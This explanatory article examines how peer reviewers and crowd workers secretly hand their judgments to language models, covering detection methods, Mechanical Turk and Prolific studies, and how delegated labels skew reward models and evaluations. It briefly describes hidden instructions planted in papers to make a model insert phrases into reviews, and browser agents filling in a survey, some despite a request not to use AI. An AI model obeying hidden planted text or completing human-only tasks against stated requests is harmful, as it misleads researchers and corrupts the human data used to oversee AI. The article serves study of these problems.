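# Reviewers and Crowd Workers Who Covertly Hand Their Judgments to Language Models

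## Human checks, hidden delegation and how it is measured

Research on artificial intelligence depends on many people to give their own judgment. Some review papers for scientific conferences. Others, called crowd workers, do small paid jobs through an online platform, such as answering survey questions, summarising texts or marking which of two chatbot replies is better. Both groups can now pass the task to a language model, a system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that produces text in reply to text. In covert delegation, a person who was asked for their own judgment has a language model produce some or all of it and does not say so.

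Covert delegation matters for the oversight of AI because developers and researchers use these judgments as an independent standard. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes one such use, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators, the people who label, rank or write data for AI systems, compare several replies from a model and mark the ones they prefer. Developers then adjust the model to fit those preferences.

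Researchers also use crowd answers to test finished systems. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, most of them in language technology. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowds, 58% had used them to evaluate model output and 38% to train models. Peer reviewers play a similar role in research about models, since they help decide which claims are published. If an annotator or reviewer secretly consults a model, their judgment comes partly from the kind of system being tested and may share its mistakes.

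### How a conference reviews a paper

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, which review full papers and often carry as much prestige as journals. Two of the largest in machine learning are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. It also had 1,728 area chairs, senior reviewers who each oversee the reviews of a set of papers and recommend a decision. The conference accepted 26.6% of the submissions.

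Reviewers first bid, indicating which papers they would like to read, and the organisers then assign the papers. For 2026, ICML aimed to give each reviewer five or six papers and allowed no reduced loads. Reviewers had four weeks, from 12 February to 12 March, to read their papers and fill in a form for each.

According to ICML's instructions, the review form has room for a summary, an assessment of strengths and weaknesses, and questions to the authors. Reviewers also score soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. The confidence score describes the reviewer more than the paper. A 5 means that the reviewer knows the related work well and has checked the mathematics carefully, so the score makes little sense if a model supplied the assessment.

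Authors then reply to the reviews, and reviewers respond and may revise their scores. The area chair reads everything, leads a discussion among the reviewers and writes a recommendation. Papers in the main track received just under four reviews on average, so one careless or machine-generated review can affect the decision, particularly for borderline papers.

Many reviewers have not volunteered. *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, by Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, sets out the conference's rules. Each submission needed a qualified reciprocal reviewer, an author who must review other papers because their own is under submission. To qualify, a reviewer needed research experience equal to that of a second-year graduate student and two peer-reviewed papers as a primary author. Anyone with four or more submissions had to serve in some role, with a few exceptions. The organisers could reject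 all the papers of a reviewer who failed in these duties.

### How buyers pay for crowd work

Amazon Mechanical Turk was for many years the best-known marketplace for crowd work. Amazon launched it in 2005 and, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026), closed it permanently on 30 September 2026. Buyers, called requesters, posted tasks with a description, a reward and a time limit. Workers browsed the tasks and chose those that seemed worth the money. Mint's *Amazon shuts down Mechanical Turk* (2026) puts the usual reward at a few cents a task.

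On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a requester could approve or reject each answer a worker submitted. The platform paid the worker on approval, and approved the work automatically if the requester did nothing within a set time. Requesters also commonly guarded against careless work by having several workers answer the same item and comparing the results. This comparison helps much less if the workers all asked the same chatbot, because their answers are then no longer independent.

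Prolific, a rival platform that many academic researchers use, works similarly. It gives the researcher 21 days to accept or reject an answer and does not charge for rejected ones. Besides losing the payment, a worker whose answer was rejected on Mechanical Turk got a lower approval rating, which could make further work harder to get, as the University of Pittsburgh warns its researchers. Participants who collect too many rejections on Prolific lose their accounts, according to Prolific's *Who should I reject?*.

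Workers had little say in any of this. *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (Kauffman, 2026) describes mass rejections of completed tasks and faulty algorithms that suspended accounts. Kauffman lived on Mechanical Turk work and later became an organizer in a workers' advocacy group. Her account is partisan, but it matters for incentives because workers earn less by being careful if honest work can also go unpaid.

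### Why a checker delegates

Paying per task rewards speed. Suppose a task pays one dollar and takes fifteen minutes by hand, so the worker earns four dollars an hour. With a chatbot, the same task takes three minutes and the rate rises to twenty dollars an hour. If the buyer accepts all handmade answers, the worker earns more with the chatbot unless the buyer rejects at least four in five of the machine-made ones. The threat to the worker's account is therefore a stronger deterrent than the lost dollar, but it works only if buyers can recognise machine-made answers. Velutharambath and colleagues cite research in which such answers passed standard quality checks.

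Money is probably not the only reason crowd workers use language models. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports on a survey of around 800 Prolific participants. Among those who used language models on open-ended questions, the most common reason given was needing help to express their thoughts. Someone who writes in a second language may see this as no different from using a spelling checker.

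Conferences do not pay reviewers, so those who use a language model save time rather than raise their hourly rate. Verma notes that much of the reviewing falls to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*, a 2025 position paper, calls reviewers "uncompensated volunteers or conscripts" and finds only two incentives for doing the job well: an award that brings free registration, and a threat to reject the reviewer's own papers, which organisers seldom carry out. To avoid trouble, a reviewer needs to submit something that passes for a review by the deadline, and a language model can produce that in a minute or two.

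Submissions to ICML rose by 277% in three years, from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) describes similar pressure at ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system for conferences on language processing. Submissions there rose by 62% between the January and May cycles of 2026 while the number of reviewers rose by 23%, so the organisers raised the compulsory reviewing assignments for authors. *Want Better ML Reviews?*, a 2026 position paper, calls universal compulsory reviewing a "slow-acting poison" for review quality, partly because it brings in people who lack the right expertise. The paper makes an argument about incentives and does not measure delegation, but the argument fits what reviewers report. Among ICML reviewers who told Kim and colleagues that some of their language model use had been inappropriate or in a grey area, common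 explanations were workload, time pressure and doubt about what was appropriate.

The person who receives a judgment seldom sees how the checker reached it. A requester gets an answer and perhaps a completion time, and an area chair gets a finished form. At ICML 2026, some reviewers were banned from using language models and others were allowed limited help, but ICML told only the reviewer which rule they had been assigned. Authors who had insisted on the ban knew that it bound all their reviewers. Other authors and the area chairs could not tell which rule applied to a given review. The system relied largely on a statement that reviewers had to sign, saying they had kept to their rule.

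### What people mean by "using" a language model

A single figure for "AI use" can combine very different acts. At the mild end, a reviewer writes a review and has a model correct the grammar. Kim and colleagues found that this was the most common use at ICML 2026, where 73.8% of the reviewers who reported using a model had edited or polished their own text with it. The next most common use, at 66.5%, was help in understanding the material, where the reviewer asks what a term means or how a proof step works and then forms an opinion alone.

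Drafting from notes is harder to classify. A reviewer writes "baselines too weak, no test on real data" and has a model expand this into three paragraphs. The verdict is the reviewer's, but the model may have supplied the reasons the authors must answer. ICML's 2026 rules did not explicitly cover expanding notes into full text.

Even the more permissive rule forbade reviewers to hand over the judgment itself. They could not ask a model for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, for key points, for an outline or for the whole review. In ICML's sample workflow, the reviewer reads the paper and may ask the model clarifying questions, then writes the summary, the strengths and weaknesses and the overall verdict without the model, and returns to it only to polish the wording.

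In practice, polishing text with a language model is hard to separate from delegating judgment to it. Velutharambath and colleagues cite work showing that even light editing by a model can change the meaning of a text, and one ICML reviewer admitted that a model might have influenced their final judgment. How much this matters depends on what the buyer or organiser wanted. For a study of how people write, polishing alone spoils the data. An annotator who only ticks "helpful" or "harmful" has no prose to polish, so using a model to pick the label delegates the whole judgment.

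Whether people hide their use of a model is separate from how they use it. ICML banned language models in reviewing in 2025 and moved to its two rules in 2026. For 2026, ICLR allowed reviewers to use a model if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the content. Prolific prohibits participants from using AI unless the task instructs them to, according to its *Introducing authenticity checks*.

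Permitted use can still be invisible to the recipient, as it was under ICML's more permissive rule. Declared use is permitted or provided by the organisers and visible to others, so the recipient can take it into account. Sometimes there is no rule, as in the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, whose instructions did not forbid generative AI. Nine of the 155 researchers surveyed said they had used it to fill in parts of the survey.

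### Five ways of measuring it

Researchers and organisers have used five methods to find out how common the practice is. Each relies on a different kind of indirect evidence about how the judgment was made.

| Method | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Population estimate | The share of machine-written text in a whole body of reviews | Who used a model, and whether it supplied wording or judgment |
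| AI-text detector | Single documents that a trained classifier judges to be machine-written | Ideas taken from a model and put into one's own words |
| Planted instruction | Reviews with chosen phrases that hidden text in the paper told a model to include | Reviewers who did not give the model that file, or who removed the phrases |
| Self-report | People who say that they used a model, and for what | People who deny it or do not answer |
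| Traces of behaviour | Pasted text, too few keystrokes, implausible speed | Retyped answers, and tasks with little or no typing |

A reviewer who uploads a paper, asks a model for the paper's three worst flaws and writes them up by hand has clearly delegated judgment. A detector would probably class the review as human, the planted phrases would not appear unless the reviewer copied them out, and a record of keystrokes would show normal typing. Only an honest answer to a survey would reveal the delegation. A reviewer who thought hard about the paper and had a model smooth the English, on the other hand, risks being wrongly flagged. Kim and colleagues cite a test by Saha and colleagues of five detectors on 50,156 reviews, in which the detectors frequently classed such polished reviews as machine-written.

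Different methods give different estimates even for one conference. Under the ICML 2026 ban, the planted instruction flagged under 2% of reviews, more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers admitted to some use, and a detector classed about half of a sample of reviews as at least partly machine-written. These figures are compatible because they count different things: copied output, people who recall any use, and text that resembles a model's.

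How honestly people report using a language model depends on how safe they feel admitting it. Prolific participants in the Stanford survey were promised that an admission would not affect their eligibility for later studies, and the ICML survey was anonymous. Both measures should reduce false denials, but neither can eliminate them, and people who feel guilty may not take part.

Behavioural checks have the advantage of not depending on style. Prolific's check looks for signs such as copying and pasting, but the company advises researchers against using it in studies that have no free text or need only very short answers, a description that fits much labelling work. Unusually fast completion is a weaker clue, because it may equally come from a person who clicked through without reading. Of the 44 researchers who told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had seen machine-made answers, 28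 had relied partly on speed.

When a method wrongly classes human work as machine-written (a false positive), a worker can lose their payment and a reviewer can have their own paper rejected. Prolific reports that its own check for language models is right in 98.7% of the cases it flags and wrongly flags 0.6% of authentic participants. The first figure depends on how common machine-made answers are. If only 10 answers in 1,000 came from a model, the check would wrongly flag about six human answers and correctly flag at most ten machine-made ones. Researchers who pay for answers act on much weaker evidence. Of the 44 who had noticed machine-made answers, 38.6% rejected the submissions, and only five had used a detection tool.

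## Crowd workers who summarised texts with chatbots

In the summer of 2023, some six months after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, three researchers at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, tried to measure how many crowd workers were already using it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid people on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that 33 to 46% of the summaries came from a language model. The estimate is based on 46 summaries, all from one task. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) still cited it three years later as a recent finding about crowd workers who produce text.

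### The Mechanical Turk study

The EPFL team adapted the task from a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost as people pass it on. Workers condensed abstracts from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, other workers condensed those summaries, and so on for several rounds. The EPFL team kept the 16 abstracts but asked for only one round of summarising. Each worker read a text of around 400 words and wrote a summary of at least 100 words, and was paid one dollar for an estimated four minutes of work. The team chose this task because it is tedious for a person and easy for a chatbot, and because the original experiment made sense only if people did the summarising. The instructions did not mention language models, so using one broke no stated rule.

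Forty-four workers submitted 48 summaries around 1 June 2023, and the researchers removed two duplicates. GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, caught only six of ten summaries the researchers had made with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector for this task. Their human-written examples were the 16 abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 experiment, which predate ChatGPT. For machine-written examples, they gave ChatGPT the same instructions as the workers and collected 20 summaries of each abstract, 320 in all. The detector was right 99% of the time on summaries it had not been trained on, and 97% of the time when it had not been trained on the abstracts either.

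Those scores come from tests on unedited ChatGPT output and writing from 2019. A worker who rewrites half of a chatbot's summary produces a mix of human and machine writing. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors recognise wholly generated survey answers fairly well but do much worse on human answers that a model has revised.

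The detector gives each summary a probability of being machine-written. The researchers counted 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as machine-written with a cut-off of 50%, and 15 (33%) with a cut-off of 98%. The published range of 33 to 46% therefore reflects the choice of cut-off and leaves out the uncertainty from having so few workers. The 95% interval is 20 to 45% for the lower figure and 31 to 61% for the higher one, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to three fifths.

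A script on the task page also recorded what workers typed, copied and pasted. The detector did not use this record, so the team could check the detector's results against it. Workers had pasted something into 41 of the 46 summaries and typed the other five. At the stricter cut-off, the detector classed all five typed summaries as human. This is only mildly reassuring, because a detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of all human texts would still class all five correctly about one time in four.

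Pasting alone is weak evidence of chatbot use, because many workers pasted in some or all of the abstract and then trimmed it. The researchers therefore measured the longest stretch of text that each pasted summary shared with its abstract. In 13 cases this was less than a tenth of the abstract's length, which suggests that the pasted text came from somewhere else. The detector classed ten of these 13 as machine-written. It may have missed the other three, or workers may have written them in a word processor. Together, the two kinds of evidence leave little doubt that many of these workers used ChatGPT, but they don't show whether a third of them did or half.

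### The repeat on Prolific

On 3 July 2023 the team ran the task again on Prolific, this time with co-authors from Microsoft Research and Prolific. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that around 30% of workers used a model when the instructions did not mention doing so. The preprint includes 168 workers, while the version published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025 includes 161 and gives the same percentages.

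For this study the researchers trained a new detector on more text, with 724 human summaries from 2019 and 1,440 that they generated with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They then turned its probabilities into an overall share in three ways:

- Counting every summary with a probability above 50% gave 33.3%, with a 95% interval of 25.9 to 40.1%.
- Averaging the probabilities, after rescaling them to match the detector's accuracy more closely, gave 35.2% (29.8 to 40.6%). Under this method, ten summaries with a probability of 30% each count as three.
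- Correcting the simple count for the detector's known errors gave 35.4% (27.8 to 43.0%).

The correction uses two error rates: the share *a* of human texts that the detector wrongly flags and the share *b* of machine-written texts that it misses. The share of all texts flagged is *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × the true share of machine-written texts, so anyone who knows *a* and *b* can solve for the true share. For example, with invented error rates of 0% for *a* and 6% for *b*, a flagged share of 33.3% would imply a true share of 33.3% / 0.94, or 35.4%.

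The three estimates are close together, which shows that the choice of formula matters little here. But they all depend on the same detector, and they would agree just as closely if it were biased. The team also took the error rates for the correction from its own training data, which contained no half-edited summaries. GPTZero, a detector built by a different company, provides a partial check. It flagged 28.5% of the same summaries.

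The paste record was again consistent with the detector's results. Only 53% of the Prolific workers had copied and pasted, against 89% on Mechanical Turk. The detector flagged 55% of the summaries that involved pasting and 9% of those that did not. Workers in the second group may have retyped a chatbot's answer, or the detector may have been wrong. If all the flags in that group were errors, and the detector made such errors equally often on all human text, the true share would be nearer 27% by the same formula.

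### Later estimates

In the Stanford survey, Zhang, Xu and Alvero asked around 800 Prolific participants directly about their use of language models. Velutharambath and colleagues report that, in the published paper (2025), 34% said they had used one for open-ended survey questions. This figure counts people who had ever done so in any survey, so it does not confirm the results of the summarising studies. According to Zulkey's *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate* (2024), about a quarter of participants sometimes used a model for help with writing, and fewer than one in ten did so very often. If they answered honestly, the share of answers that came from a model was probably well below a third.

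Participants who were new to Prolific, male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using a chatbot. If a researcher compared the opinions of such groups, the differences might therefore reflect how much of the text a chatbot wrote.

In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked several OpenAI models whether a machine had written each answer in seven surveys. Four were from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and served as a control. The other three were from 2023 and 2024. GPT-3.5 flagged 6% of the 2021 answers, on average, and 31% of the later ones. GPT-4 flagged 42% of the 2021 answers, which were presumably all human, and 54% of the later ones.

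The error correction brings these results closer together. If the 2021 figures are the false-positive rates and the models missed nothing, the later share is about 26% according to GPT-3.5 and 20% according to GPT-4. The correction can fail for single surveys, though. In one survey from July 2023, GPT-4 flagged 32% of the answers, a lower rate than in 2021, so the corrected share would be negative. GPT-3.5 flagged 49% of the same answers.

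Zhang and her co-authors also tried a much stricter test. They generated answers to the survey questions in advance and looked for submissions that closely matched them. This flagged 2 to 3% of the later answers and well under 1% of the earlier ones. The result is best read as a minimum, because a worker who words the request differently will get a different answer.

In July and August 2025, two years after the summarising studies, Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk and recorded copying and pasting (*A Penny for Your Prompts*, 2026). They counted participants as suspected users of a language model if they admitted using one, copied a question and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or pasted text as many times as there were open-ended questions. Four of the 50 participants on Prolific (8%) met this definition, compared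 with 41 of the 49 on Mechanical Turk (83.7%), although all of them had approval ratings above 98%.

The Prolific figure does not show that use had fallen since 2023. With 50 people, the true share could be anywhere from about 2 to 19%, and writing a few sentences of opinion about drones takes less work than summarising a clinical trial. The record would also miss anyone who retyped a model's answer. The Mechanical Turk figure may reflect the platform's accounts as much as its workers, since 40.8% of the participants there had closely related internet addresses, a possible sign of coordination. Amazon has since closed the platform, so nobody can repeat that half of the comparison.

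### Requests and obstacles

On 23 July 2023 the EPFL team and its partners tested whether a buyer can prevent such use. They randomly divided 720 Prolific workers into nine groups of roughly 80 and gave them the same summarising task. One third of the workers received the ordinary instructions, one third an indirect request to summarise the abstract "in your own words", and one third a direct request not to use ChatGPT or other AI models, with a warning that the researchers would be monitoring. Within each third, some workers saw the abstract as ordinary text, some saw it as an image they could not copy, and some worked on a page with copying and pasting disabled. The table gives the detector's estimate for each group. The 95% intervals extend roughly four to seven percentage points either side of these estimates.

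| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy-pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

According to the paper's summary, the measures cut use by about half. That figure refers to a direct request combined with an obstacle, which lowered the estimate from 27.6% to just under 16%, a fall of a little over two fifths. Single measures had smaller effects. On average across the table, showing the abstract as an image lowered the estimate by about eight percentage points, disabling copy-pasting by seven, and the direct request by six. The indirect request lowered it by two, which could easily be due to chance.

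The team also measured use in two other ways. In one, they looked for near-certain traces, such as the blank lines that ChatGPT's web page added to copied text, or a finishing time too short even for someone who reads and types fast. They found such traces for 10.9% of workers who got no request and faced no obstacle, and for none of those who got a direct request and could not paste. Part of that drop is automatic, because workers who cannot paste cannot leave the blank lines.

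The other measure was a question after the task about whether workers had used AI tools, with a promise that the answer would affect neither their payment nor their account. In the group with no request and no obstacle, 15.8% admitted using them. In the group with only the direct request, 3.0% did, although the detector's estimate for that group was 24%. Some of those workers may well have kept using a model but become less willing to admit it. Across the whole experiment, 31 workers left near-certain traces of model use, and only 11 of them admitted it. Of the other 689 workers, 31 admitted it.

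Later trials are also inconclusive. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI users among 50 Prolific participants they had asked to agree to work without AI, and four among 50 they had not asked, but the groups are too small to rule out chance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* examined Prolific participants who pasted text after being told not to use outside models, and concluded that much of the text probably came from a model.

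On Mechanical Turk, Xu and Malkin disabled copy-pasting for 51 participants and estimated that at least 27.5% may still have used a model. This figure is only loosely comparable with the 83.7% for the first group, because the main signs of use in that group were copying and pasting. The quality of the answers was also poor. In 29.4% of the submissions, participants gave answers like "yes" to questions that needed a sentence, or irrelevant answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policies. Another 13.7% had no keystroke data, perhaps because the participants had switched off the script that blocked pasting.

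Since the 2023 experiment, software that operates a web browser by itself has come onto the market. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) distinguishes between participants who use a model to help with some answers and those who have it complete the whole study. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of the second kind among their participants, so in February 2026 they themselves tested three commercial agents on the drone survey.

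When told only to fill out the survey, Perplexity's agent completed it in ten out of ten runs, Claude in five and Gemini in none. When the survey opened with a request not to use AI, Claude completed it in none of 30 runs and Perplexity in seven of 30. A plain request may therefore stop some agents even if their users would ignore it. But these were default versions with short prompts, and a determined user could give more detailed instructions.

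### Good summaries that resemble each other

The Prolific study also compared how many key terms from the abstracts appeared in summaries the detector flagged and in those it didn't. The 2019 experiment had marked these terms, which described things like a trial's participants, treatment and outcomes. Human readers tended to give better ratings to summaries that kept more of them. In the 2023 data, the flagged summaries kept 40.1% of the key terms and the others kept 31.2%. By this standard, chatbot use benefited a buyer who only wanted good summaries.

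Asking workers directly not to use a model made their summaries slightly worse, with 5.8% fewer key terms kept. The researchers suggest that these workers became wary of reusing phrases from the abstract, which is a legitimate way to summarise.

The flagged summaries were also more alike, an effect known as homogenisation. For each abstract, the researchers compared every pair of summaries and measured the longest sequence of words that both contained in the same order. The score was 45.6% for flagged summaries and 27.1% for the rest. A second measure, which compares meaning more than exact wording, was also higher for the flagged summaries, at 91.4 against 87.4.

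Part of this difference may come from how the researchers sorted the summaries. They had trained the detector to recognise texts that resemble ChatGPT's output, and such texts will tend to resemble each other. Xu and Malkin avoided this problem by sorting participants by pasting and admissions of model use, without looking at style. On a question about how drone operators should handle personal data, suspected model answers had an average similarity of 0.535, against 0.347 for the others. The human answers differed more from each other even though they typically touched on only one theme, compared with four for the suspected answers. However, most of the suspected users were on Mechanical Turk, so shared accounts may explain some of the resemblance.

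*An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) also found clusters of falsified answers that followed one pattern in two surveys. In one survey, the answers moved from background to a concrete struggle to an uplifting reflection. A researcher who read only one of them might take it for a sincere story.

How much harm this does depends on why someone collected the answers. A study of how people lose information when they summarise would instead measure how ChatGPT loses it. Surveys about prejudice could understate it. Zulkey reports that Zhang, Xu and Alvero compared model-written answers with human ones from before ChatGPT's release, and found the human answers more concrete, more emotional and more likely to contain dehumanising language about Black Americans, Democrats and Republicans. If enough participants used a model, hostility would seem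 to have declined even though only the wording had changed.

### What researchers do when they notice

In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026, 44 of the 100 respondents who had collected free-text answers from crowds had seen answers that they believed a model had written. One suspicious answer was enough for a researcher to be counted, so this is not the share of answers that models wrote. The figure rose to 60% among those with more than five years of experience, so it probably also depends on skill at spotting such answers. People who worry about the problem may also have been keener to fill in the survey.

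Nearly all of the 44 had expected machine-written answers, and 31 had taken precautions. Of these, 21 had warned workers about using language models, ten had disabled copy-pasting, and 19 had added questions to test attention, though current models easily pass ordinary attention tests. Another ten had expected such answers but done nothing, half of them because they did not know what to do.

After finding suspicious answers, 25 of the 44 excluded them, 12 kept them with a label, and six kept them with no special treatment (some did more than one of these). Seventeen blocked the workers concerned, while 13 took no action. If the suspicion is wrong, excluding answers removes plain or polished human writing from the data. Velutharambath and colleagues recommend running the analysis with and without the suspected answers and reporting whether the results change.

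Speed is a poor guide to whether a worker used a model, though many of these researchers had relied on it. In the 2023 Prolific experiment, workers who admitted using a model finished in 21.9% less time than the others, but the difference shrank where the researchers had made models harder to use. The workers Xu and Malkin suspected of using a model were, if anything, slower, with a median time of about ten minutes against six for the rest.

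### From summaries to judgments

All of these figures concern text that workers had to write. Summarising is a nearly ideal task to delegate to a chatbot, because the chatbot does it well, the instructions work unchanged as a prompt, and the worker saves several minutes. The Mechanical Turk study says that its result may not apply to tasks that are hard for models.

The *Communications of the ACM* version goes further, arguing that workers will probably use models for multiple-choice questions and image labelling too, if they don't already. This is a sensible expectation, because models can handle more kinds of task every year, workers have always looked for ways to earn more per hour, and many already use browser tools to speed up their work. However, the study did not measure whether the practice had spread to these tasks. Choosing between two labels can take a few seconds, and asking a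 chatbot may take longer, but a buyer would find chatbot use harder to notice in a label than in prose. Separate evidence is needed about paid annotators who label data for AI systems.

Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question to check that participants had understood a paragraph. Three leading chatbots all answered it correctly, but only 67.4% of the suspected model users did, compared with 90.9% of the other participants. Many of them had apparently pasted model-written text into the open questions and clicked through the rest themselves without much care. The suspected model users also gave different opinions from other participants on six of the nine multiple-choice opinion questions. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones filming them in private spaces such as bedrooms. Xu and Malkin could not tell whether this difference came from a model's bias or from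 careless clicking, since either could have produced it.

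## Paid annotators who label data for AI systems

Annotators often answer with a single click, such as marking a comment as toxic, picking a category from a list or choosing the better of two chatbot replies. These answers contain no writing, so a detector that examines writing style cannot show whether the annotator made the judgment or copied it from a chatbot.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of how many of the labels paid annotators submit come from language models. Researchers have measured how strongly model suggestions sway annotators and how hard it is to tell model labels from human ones. The evidence that paid annotators secretly delegate their labeling to models comes mostly from journalists and leaked company documents.

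### Looking for delegation without any text

Forty-four researchers told Velutharambath and colleagues that they had noticed machine-made answers, and they relied heavily on the wording to spot them. Twenty-eight pointed to a style that resembled AI writing, 19 to overly fluent or generic answers, and 14 to leftover formatting marks. Someone who buys labels has none of these clues and can only look at what annotators do on the page or at patterns across many answers.

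Aquilina, Li and Lin (2026), in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*, came closest to counting the annotators who covertly use AI. They paid Prolific participants 10 dollars an hour to read Reddit posts and judge whether each writer showed no distress, mild distress, or at least moderate distress. The researchers told participants not to use AI, blocked known browser agents, which can fill in whole questionnaires without a person, and flagged anyone who copied text on the task page. During the practice round, 38% of the people who began the study were flagged and did not continue.

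This figure could be too high or too low. Annotators can judge how distressed a post's writer is without copying the post, so copying is suspicious. But some people copy text to translate it or look up a word, and the researchers did not see where the text went. Even in *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, the detector classed nearly half of the summaries that involved copying as human. The figure could be too low because the check would miss anyone who photographed the screen with a phone.

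### From a chatbot's choice to a trained model

A delegated label can enter a language model in four steps:

1. The annotator sees a question and two replies from the model that a developer is training.
2. The annotator pastes all of this into a chatbot and asks which reply is better. The chatbot picks the longer one.
3. The annotator clicks on the longer reply, and the developer stores the click as a human preference. Nothing in the record shows how the annotator decided.
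4. The developer uses many such choices to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply people will prefer, and then adjusts the first model to score well with it. The developer can also use the choices as a test, by counting how often "people" preferred the new model to a rival.

Reward models commonly give each reply a score *r* and predict that people will prefer reply A to reply B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)). Suppose that people don't care about length and choose the longer reply half the time, while a chatbot always chooses it. If annotators delegate 30% of their choices to the chatbot, the longer reply wins 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 100% = 65% of the comparisons. To predict that rate, the reward model must score longer replies higher by ln(0.65 / 0.35), or about 0.62. The developer then uses these scores to train a language model, which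 learns to be wordy even though people don't prefer longer replies.

A real chatbot's preferences would be less absolute, so the effect would be smaller. Annotators who consult the same chatbot all shift the results towards its preferences, whereas careless annotators who click at random add noise and pull every comparison towards 50%. Collecting more labels averages out the random clicks but not the chatbot's preferences.

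### How delegated labels flatter a model

Aquilina and colleagues found a bias that could spread in this way. When members of a community saw no distress or only mild distress in a post, freely downloadable models gave the right level only 31 to 44% of the time, mostly because they overestimated it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also tended to overestimate distress in these posts, although Claude Opus 4 was more cautious. People from outside the community overestimated distress about as often as they underestimated it (18% and 19% of cases).

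In a hypothetical example, a developer tests two models on 1,000 posts with one label each. Annotators secretly got 300 of the labels from a chatbot, and these are spread evenly over the posts. Model A shares the chatbot's bias and Model B does not.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people's own labels | 60% | 65% |
| Agreement with the chatbot's labels | 90% | 60% |
| Measured agreement with "human" labels | 69% | 63.5% |

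For Model A, the measured figure is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 69%. Its measured agreement with humans has risen by nine percentage points, although people's judgments haven't changed and the model hasn't improved. Model B is closer to human judgment but now appears worse. With these numbers, the ranking reverses once annotators delegate more than one label in seven.

A developer who knew the share of delegated labels could correct for it by subtracting the chatbot's contribution from Model A's score and dividing by the remaining share, which gives (69 − 27) / 0.7 = 60%. But nobody has an estimate of that share for labels.

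Collecting several labels per item and keeping the majority's answer helps when annotators agree but can make matters worse when they disagree, which is when a developer most needs human judgment. Suppose that three annotators each delegate 30% of their labels, independently of one another, to a chatbot that would label a certain post "distress". If all three would have answered "no distress", the result changes only if at least two delegate, which happens 21.6% of the time. If they would have split two to one for "no distress", the result changes if at least one of the two in the majority delegates, which happens 51% of the time.

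### What suggestions do to human labels

These examples assume that annotators copy the chatbot's answer, but an annotator might instead look at it and then decide for themselves. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how independent annotators' judgments remain in that case, using more than 7,000 annotations from 410 Prolific workers.

The main task used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccine decisions during the pandemic. Annotators chose from 20 labels, such as "Mistrust or Skepticism", and could give an excerpt several or none. Five people read each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it. One group worked without help. Three other groups saw labels that GPT-4 had suggested, either as plain "suggested tags", as tags described as coming from AI, or as choices already highlighted on the form.

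When the five annotators worked without help, a majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested for an excerpt. When they could see the suggestions, a majority chose 81 to 87%. All five agreed on 8% of GPT-4's labels without help and on 38% when the form highlighted those labels in advance. A manager who treats agreement among annotators as a sign of quality would have seen this as a large improvement.

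The researchers then scored each model, unchanged, against both sets of labels. They used F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a model finds more of the reference labels and adds fewer others. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as plain tags. Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, scored 0.44 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions.

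The suggestions would also have changed what a health department learned from the conversations. Unassisted annotators found four excerpts in which people based their vaccine decisions on data, which made this the rarest personal motive. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which made that motive tied for second most common.

The assisted labels may have been better. Someone with 20 labels to consider will overlook some, and a suggestion may remind them of one. Annotators rated the suggestions between somewhat and very helpful, and they failed simple comprehension questions no more often than the unassisted group. But the labeling was a matter of interpretation and had no answer key, so the experiment can't show which set of labels was right. Either way, a score of 0.79 partly measures how readily people accept GPT-4's suggestions, so it is a poor test of GPT-4.

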